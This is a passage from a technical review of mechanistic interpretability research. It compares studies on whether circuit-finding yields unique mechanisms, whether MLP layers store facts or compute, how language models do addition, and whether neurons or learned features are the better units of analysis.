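Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, so the correct continuation was D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed sample, and did this three times. Running ACDC on each model with each set of words produced 75 circuits. Unlike Mahale, they kept the method and settings fixed for each model and changed only the inputs.

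The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38% of their combined connections. But these differences had little effect on performance. The researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

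In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict common core lacked. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits. They recommend running it at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

A control experiment checked whether the tests could detect a real difference. It used small transformers trained either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and the connections specific to one did not help with the other. However, the two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one would fail on the other anyway. The control therefore shows that the tests can separate circuits that do different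 tasks, but they would not have distinguished two algorithms that both copy correctly.

The better evidence for a single mechanism is that most of the heads already known to perform copying belong to the common core. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands and obtained an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 94% in the four larger models. But they made these swaps in the full model and at late layers, where the activation may hold little more than the answer, so the result doesn't show that the extracted circuits take the same steps.

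### What would reconcile the two studies

Makou and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on average accuracy. Mahale instead asks whether two circuits succeed on the same sentences, and corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Two circuits that are each right on 95% of sentences, but whose errors are independent, agree on 90.5% of sentences and have a kappa of zero. Kappa would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same sentences. Makou and colleagues also report these figures in an appendix, and the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do.

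| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues, four larger models |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Settings of the analysis | Words in the prompts |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51% to 95%, rising with size | Mostly 80% to 97% |
| Agreement on which examples are right | 60% | 78% to 93% |
| Kappa | 0.015 | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands |

Mahale takes the low kappa as proof that the circuits are not interchangeable. But Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits from one band and count them as doing the same computation, even though those circuits also have a kappa near zero. If a low kappa rules out interchangeability in one study, it also rules it out in the other.

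About a third of the circuits in Mahale's pool have only 10 connections, and circuits that small are right about half the time. These weak circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which the circuits were right on 95% of sentences. The errors may also come from the activations that replace the rest of the model. In that case, even a single circuit would fail on different sentences each time it received new replacement values.

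Running each circuit several times with new replacement values would test this by showing how closely its results agree across runs. If the kappa between runs is also near zero, the measure can't distinguish one mechanism from two. If it is high, the differences between circuits are real. Researchers could then take the accurate circuits from Mahale's pool, match them for size, and intervene on the same variable in each, such as the signal for which name is repeated. Circuits that share a mechanism should respond in the same way. Neither study has tried this. It is also unclear how far their results extend, because Mahale covers one task and one model, with a second model planned, and Makou and colleagues repeated only their main comparisons on a second task, subject-verb agreement.

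### Training the same network again

Mahale, and Makou and colleagues, analysed one trained copy of each model, but training the same architecture again can produce a different solution. The fly model allows an unusually clean test of this because all 50 copies have the same wiring and learned the same task. Dhawan began with 21 core cell types and added up to 15 others, one at a time, until at least six of the eight motion-sensitive types responded roughly as in the full model. This worked in 25 of the 50 copies. The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, but much of the rest varied. Because the search makes the best single addition at each step, its failure in the other 25 copies does not prove that they have no such circuit.

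The effects of silencing the output of the T4 and T5 cells also varied between copies. Forty copies reproduced their normal response on at most two of eight test clips, while two copies still did so on six. Part of the damage may have been to the final readout, which receives eight of its 34 inputs from these cells. Still, a researcher who examined only one of those two copies could have concluded that motion detection doesn't need the cells. Even when biology fixes the wiring, an account of one trained copy has to be tested on the others before it can be applied to them.

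### Limits on accounts that use a stand-in

Many accounts describe the features of an SAE or transcoder instead of the layer itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a formal standard for such stand-ins. A transcoder $T$ is $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP layer over a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\max_{h \in S}\; \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - T(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta,$$

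which means that no entry of the output ever differs by more than $\delta$. The set $S$ covers the activations that arise when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms, as well as everything in between. Verification software certifies an upper limit on the smallest valid $\delta$, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower limit.

For GPT-2, both limits rose towards the later layers, so a conservative verifier does not fully explain the loss of accuracy there. Ladner and Althoff argue that the gap eventually becomes too large for meaningful interpretation. Using the verifier while training an SAE for one layer reduced the certified limit by about 90%.

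A small $\delta$ still would not make the features unique. If two transcoders are each within $\delta$ of the layer, their outputs are within $2\delta$ of each other, however different their features are. Ladner and Althoff did not compare rival stand-ins, but they measured how stable a single stand-in's features are. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap for GPT-2's SAEs corresponded to about 11 of the 20 most active features staying the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 stayed the same. Other models' SAEs were often more stable. Even after the improved training, the number of features they could guarantee would stay in the top 20 was only two or three.

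Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits, so a faithful stand-in should sometimes change too. The verifiers also can't yet follow a set of inputs through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff had to build the set separately at each layer.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers are content with an account that lets them predict and control a model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search (DAS) partly by arguing that its directions are useful for prediction and control even if they run partly through dormant pathways. Méloux and colleagues think that dispute was really about what an explanation is for. They also note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions.

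Others want to know which mechanism the network uses. Méloux and colleagues note that people look for a single coherent explanation and feel they lack understanding when incompatible ones remain. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale argues that such a document is of little use if a second analyst could have filed a contradictory one. Mahale would accept a claim only if a large share of reasonable analyses support it, and sets the lowest threshold at 80%. The most common claim about IOI had 41% support. This rule measures agreement rather than truth, and large random circuits would satisfy it.

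Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who want a unique account. An account could be required to cover all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out, or to pass many different kinds of test. They doubt that uniqueness is always achievable, because the constraints it requires may be unrealistic.

The comparison with physics works only when two accounts make the same predictions about everything anyone might do with the model. Accounts that fit one test equally well often differ on the next. On the capital questions, "these neurons hold the answer" and "these neurons supply a constant" both fit the results of setting the neurons to zero, but only the second fits the results of swapping activations between questions. Someone who relied on the first account to change which city the model names would have edited the wrong neurons.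 So even researchers who care only about prediction and control have a reason to separate rival accounts wherever a feasible test can do so.

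## Do MLP layers store memories or carry out computations?

Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about what MLP layers do in language models. Some describe them as memories in which each neuron detects a stored pattern and produces a stored response. Others say they compute new results from their inputs. The dispute concerns most of the network, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Researchers have tested these accounts on behaviours such as recalling facts and adding numbers.

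### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the memory account. They rewrite the usual formula for an MLP layer as a sum over neurons. If the rows $k_i$ of a matrix $K$ hold the neurons' input weights and the rows $v_i$ of a matrix $V$ hold their output weights, then, leaving out the biases,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

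where $f$ is the layer's nonlinear function. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$.

Engineers had already built networks with an explicit memory, which compares an input with a list of keys and returns a weighted mix of the values attached to them. The formula for such a memory is the same as the MLP's, except that $f$ is a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. By analogy, $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text and $v_i$ is a value that promotes certain next tokens. For example, a key might detect phrases about a period of time that end in "a", and its value might promote "while".

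Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as passages that end with the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

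The results for values were weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the matrix that produces the logits to rank all tokens, then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the neuron's most activating passage. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still failed. The test is strict, since a useful value may promote many suitable tokens. The lower layers may also represent tokens differently from the output.

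A single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues therefore describe the output as a composition of many memories.

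All of this evidence is observational. The 25 passages that activate a neuron most strongly are also little guide to what it contributes on the far more numerous inputs that activate it moderately. Nor does the study compare neurons with random directions, which might pick out similar-looking passages too. A later paper reports in its title that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but a neuron can be easy to interpret without being a memory.

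Any MLP layer can be written as a sum over keys and values, even one with random weights, so the formula isn't evidence for the memory account. The networks that multiply permutations have the same form, but the best account of them describes a calculation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory, and applies an editing method based on that idea to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The memory account is falsifiable only if it specifies which patterns the keys detect and what the values contribute in response.

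### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the account more specific by claiming that a few neurons express each fact. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

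$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

They kept only neurons that scored high on most of the prompts expressing the same fact, aiming to exclude neurons that respond to wording or grammar. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

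Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for their high activation had almost no effect. But the integral above equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero, so the researchers selected neurons for almost the same effect they later measured. They also adjusted the selection threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of the method.

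Two other results do not have this problem. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web passages that contained both parts of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. The researchers also tried to change the model's answers by editing the value vectors of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. So the neurons have some influence on particular facts, but in most cases they do not control the answer.

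### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers instead of neurons. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising and uses three runs:

1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
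3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention output recovered only 1.6. Based on these results, the researchers proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. These figures measure probability, and the same MLP layers stand out much less when researchers measure the logit difference.

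To test whether the weights of these layers store the facts, Meng and colleagues developed *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME). It treats the layer's second matrix, $W$, as a memory whose key $k_*$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name. This differs from the 2020 account, in which every neuron has its own key. ROME first searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. It then changes the matrix to

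$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ records which activation patterns commonly occur together. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the layer now produces the new vector for this subject. A pattern $k$ for which $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k = 0$ gets the same output as before, which is why the edit can leave other facts alone.

The researchers compared methods on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table shows how often the new answer became more likely than the old one, both on the edited prompt and on paraphrases of it, and how often the old answer stayed more likely for similar subjects to which it still applied. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three rates.

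| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Editing the knowledge neurons was hardly better than doing nothing, although Dai and colleagues had developed that method for BERT. ROME also worked best on average in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

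### What a successful edit shows

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gets right, they traced the MLP layers and measured how well ROME worked at nine layers. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

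A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost completely in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variance for tracing to explain. But the result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for measures based on paraphrases and similar subjects. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which closely resembles tracing itself, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

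This result is compatible with the memory account. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer may then override what other layers contribute. But the result means that a successful edit can't be used as evidence that the edited layer already held the fact. ROME searches for a vector that produces the desired answer, so its success shows that the layer can control the answer. Alignment maps raise the same problem, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda suggested dormant pathways as one reason editing can succeed where tracing finds little.

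Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. A researcher who wants to confirm a claim about location therefore needs a test of location.

### Grammar neurons and edits that do not spread

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accepted that the methods find something and asked whether it should be called "knowledge". They first applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", BERT has to choose "those" over "that" because "horses" is plural. They found two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared in every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared in 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that".

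Grammar was as localised as facts by the method's own measures, and in the same top layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often comes before a plural one, so the neuron did not follow the rules of grammar exactly. The researchers concluded that the neurons reflect how often words occur together. Suppressing them overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices, so the rest of the model mostly determines the answer.

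Niu and colleagues tested whether facts changed by the editing method ROME behaved like things the model knows. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, ROME changed the edited statement in at least 96% of cases but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that an account of factual recall also has to cover attention and the rest of the circuit.

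The grammar result is strong evidence against treating the selected neurons as a special store of facts, because the same method selects similar neurons for a behaviour that involves no facts. The evidence from reversed statements is weaker, because a memory with narrow entries, such as a separate one for each direction of an association, would also fail the reversal test. Meng and colleagues had already reported that the model stores the two directions separately, so that changing both takes two edits. The failures show that any such entry covers less than what people mean by a fact, but they do not show whether MLP layers hold such entries.

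Niu and colleagues say the same about the 2020 account. They broadly accept its claim that neurons respond to patterns people can interpret, but they reject the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that better mechanistic understanding may not help researchers change a model. They think the edits failed because the understanding behind them was too simple.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, still lists as a hypothesis the claim that MLP layers encode knowledge. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) cites successful editing as evidence that facts are located in these layers, an inference that the 2023 study undermined. *MemoryLLM* (2026) trains MLP layers on vectors for single tokens without context, so that each token always retrieves the same output. The memory account is therefore true of this model by design, but that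 is not evidence about ordinary transformers, whose MLP layers receive information mixed from the whole text.

### Three accounts of addition

A model is unlikely to have memorised every sum it can do, though it could answer "6 + 8 =" from memory. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) propose that models remember rules instead of answers. They treat each neuron as a key that detects a numerical pattern and a value that promotes answers fitting it. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies 158, but their small contributions together favour it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

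The researchers first found a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers with an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. This score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so it does not mean that the circuit solves 96% of problems. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness. Of these neurons, 91% matched at least one heuristic on the researchers' list.

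Setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy on problems that fit it from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. In a second test, the researchers used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons should matter for it. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. This is a good control because both groups contain neurons that matter for arithmetic.

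Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do use an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size together with its position on several circles:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

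where $C$ is a fitted matrix. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as on a clock. Earlier work had found this method in small transformers trained on modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that those networks use the formulas for the sum of two angles, such as

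$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers convert that into an answer. To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for the first number with its fitted helix. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of similar size. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

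Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula to the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. The fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. But the formula includes terms for $a + b$ as well as for $a$ and $b$, so it would also fit a neuron that follows a rule such as "the sum ends in 5". So a good fit does not show how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines, and that the clock method may be one of several that the models use.

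The third account comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced how features interact inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A review of the paper describes the features it found for addition as "lookup table" features. One is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It supplies only the last digit, so something else in the model has to determine the size of the sum.

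| Account | What the neurons or features do | What it predicts | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Detect numerical patterns and promote fitting answers | Removing one heuristic mainly harms problems that fit it | About 1.5% of neurons per layer suffice, and 91% of those fit a listed heuristic |
| Rotation on a helix | Combine the angles of two numbers, then read off the sum | Changing the angles changes the answer to match | Fitted inputs for 1% of neurons give about 75% of performance |
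| Lookup features | Recognise a pair of last digits and promote the right final digit | Changing one feature mainly changes the last digit | Traced on individual prompts, with no comparable percentage |

These shares have different baselines and measure different things, so the account with the highest percentage is not necessarily the best.

### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

The three accounts are largely compatible. On the circle with period 10, the digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 180, the position of 5. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 also gives 5. A set of such features could produce the circular representation of the sum if each wrote the position of its answer into the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features for addition but regard them as part of a larger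 mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that a single label such as "addition" can hide "an interacting plurality" of mechanisms.

The accounts disagree only about how the MLP layers turn two numbers into a sum. Either the neurons approximate the trigonometric formula, which treats all numbers alike, or they apply separate rules whose effects happen to agree. The removal experiments don't show which is right. If a model spread a rotation over many neurons, each active on only part of a circle, removing one group would also mainly harm the sums in that part. Lookup features need a further check because Anthropic's method describes the model using the features of a trained stand-in. Pressure for sparsity made Olah's toy transcoder memorise a common input, and it could also favour lookup features over a calculation spread across many neurons.

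In a later test that bears on all three, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model could answer in at least three ways. It could retrieve "February" as a stored association, rotate by six steps on a circle of twelve months, or add 6 and 8 and convert 14 into a month. An interchange intervention can distinguish these because the same site would hold different contents under each.

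Using distributed alignment search (DAS), the researchers located the step at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 95% for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and IIA for the answer reached 100%. They then copied the answer's activation from the month question into an ordinary sum. The model output 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Across all such interventions, it output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It also output different numbers for questions whose sums were 3 and 15, although both mean March.

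These results count against a stored association between the question and the month, which would not contain the number 14. They also count against rotation on a circle of twelve, which would make 3 and 15 identical. The model represents months on such a circle at the month token, but the researchers could not reliably find the circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. So a circular representation does not prove that the model calculates by rotating on that circle. Similarly, the evidence for the helix representation is much stronger than the evidence for the method of adding.

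Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses to add, whether the problem involves months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. The neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10, and writes it to the matching circle. Directions learned only from plain sums could also steer the answers about months, though the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold. These findings support the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. They also partly fit the bag of heuristics, because each group responds to one numerical regularity. But they cover only addition, whereas the heuristics account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division, and roughly 45% of the important neurons differ from one operation to another.

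The same experiment explains some of the model's mistakes. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activation into a sum still gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the MLP in layer 18 had added correctly, and the error arose later, when the model converted the number into a month.

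## Neurons or features: two decompositions of the same layer

Feucht and colleagues used 28 neurons to describe how Llama adds numbers, while Anthropic's researchers described addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from a trained replacement for its MLP layers. Researchers can decompose any MLP layer either way, and the two descriptions conflict only when someone claims that only one of them uses the units the network computes with. For several years most researchers made that claim for learned features, but in 2026 a series of papers made it for neurons.

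### The case for learned features

A **polysemantic** neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

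The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed how it can arise in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network receives a list of features $x$, compresses it into a shorter list of hidden numbers $h$, and tries to restore the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. If the features are often present, the trained network represents the most important ones in directions at right angles and does not represent the rest. If they are rare, it represents more features than it has hidden dimensions, and their directions overlap. For instance, the directions of five equally important features in two hidden dimensions can form a regular pentagon.

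Suppose the five directions are 72 degrees apart and 1.2 units long, $b$ is −0.45 for every feature, and an active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Restored values of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network reproduces it intact, because the negative bias cancels its small overlap with its neighbours. When features 1 and 3 are both present, they disappear from the output and leave a false trace of feature 2, which lies between them. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about one input in 1,000, so the network gains three extra features with little interference. If each is present on half of the inputs, two or more occur together on 81% of inputs.

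The first hidden number is positive for features 1, 2 and 5 and negative for 3 and 4. A researcher who studied only that number would find an arbitrary mixture, but one who looked along the five directions could tell the features apart. On this account, MLP neurons are like the hidden numbers, and researchers have to learn the directions with an SAE or a transcoder. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first identifying the features, then the circuits through which they interact. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff still started from the premise that MLP neurons are "densely entangled and polysemantic".

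Researchers proposed transcoders to simplify circuits that pass through MLP layers, which SAEs alone don't do. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit that passes from one SAE feature through the MLP layer to another therefore has to include all those neurons. A transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so a circuit built from transcoder features can leave the neurons out.

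### The case for neurons

Rotating the toy model's two hidden numbers and adjusting the weights to match would not change its output, so the individual numbers have no special status. In an MLP layer, a rotation would change what the layer computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers therefore call the neurons a *privileged basis*. This structure somewhat favors aligning the network's concepts with individual neurons. Neurons also reproduce the layer's output exactly, require no extra training and are the same for every researcher who studies the model.

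Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. In the first case it adds its output vector to the stream, and in the second it adds the opposite vector. A researcher who pools the two kinds of text will see a polysemantic neuron, even if each sign has a single job. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the two signs *poles*.

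In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to *recursive generalisation*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Because that phrase doesn't contain "iy", the neuron's inputs look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know its history.

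Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition, some of which came from his own work with Chris Olah. They had found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture meant to improve learning in deep layers, with the same network size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a network of the same size should have mixed concepts as much as before.

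The 90% figure is much less secure than the InceptionV1 result. As Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what the auditor regards as one thing. An auditor who accepts "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy" will find fewer polysemantic neurons than one who doesn't.

### How many units a circuit needs

For years, circuits built from neurons came out much larger than circuits built from SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* attributes this to two choices in the comparisons. Earlier researchers had treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, but these entries come after the layer's second weight matrix and are not a privileged basis. They had also estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method.

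The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They ranked the units by estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, set the others to their average values, and measured the difference between the two verbs' logits on 40 new pairs. Using the MLP's neurons as units, instead of the entries of its output vector, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each unit's effect more accurately, with a method called RelP, closed the rest of the gap with SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores for both faithfulness and the removal test.

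They then repeated a case from Anthropic's work on features, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any other group also changed the top answer, except the one for the general idea of a state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

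The agreement result removes a reason to prefer SAE features, but it does not favour neurons, since both kinds of circuit do equally well. The capitals case is weaker evidence about how readable the circuit is, because the researchers picked the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and left 234 unexplained. They also chose the strength of each intervention from a range.

A circuit for one task is also much smaller than the set of neurons a model needs for ordinary text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons on each token, the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%.

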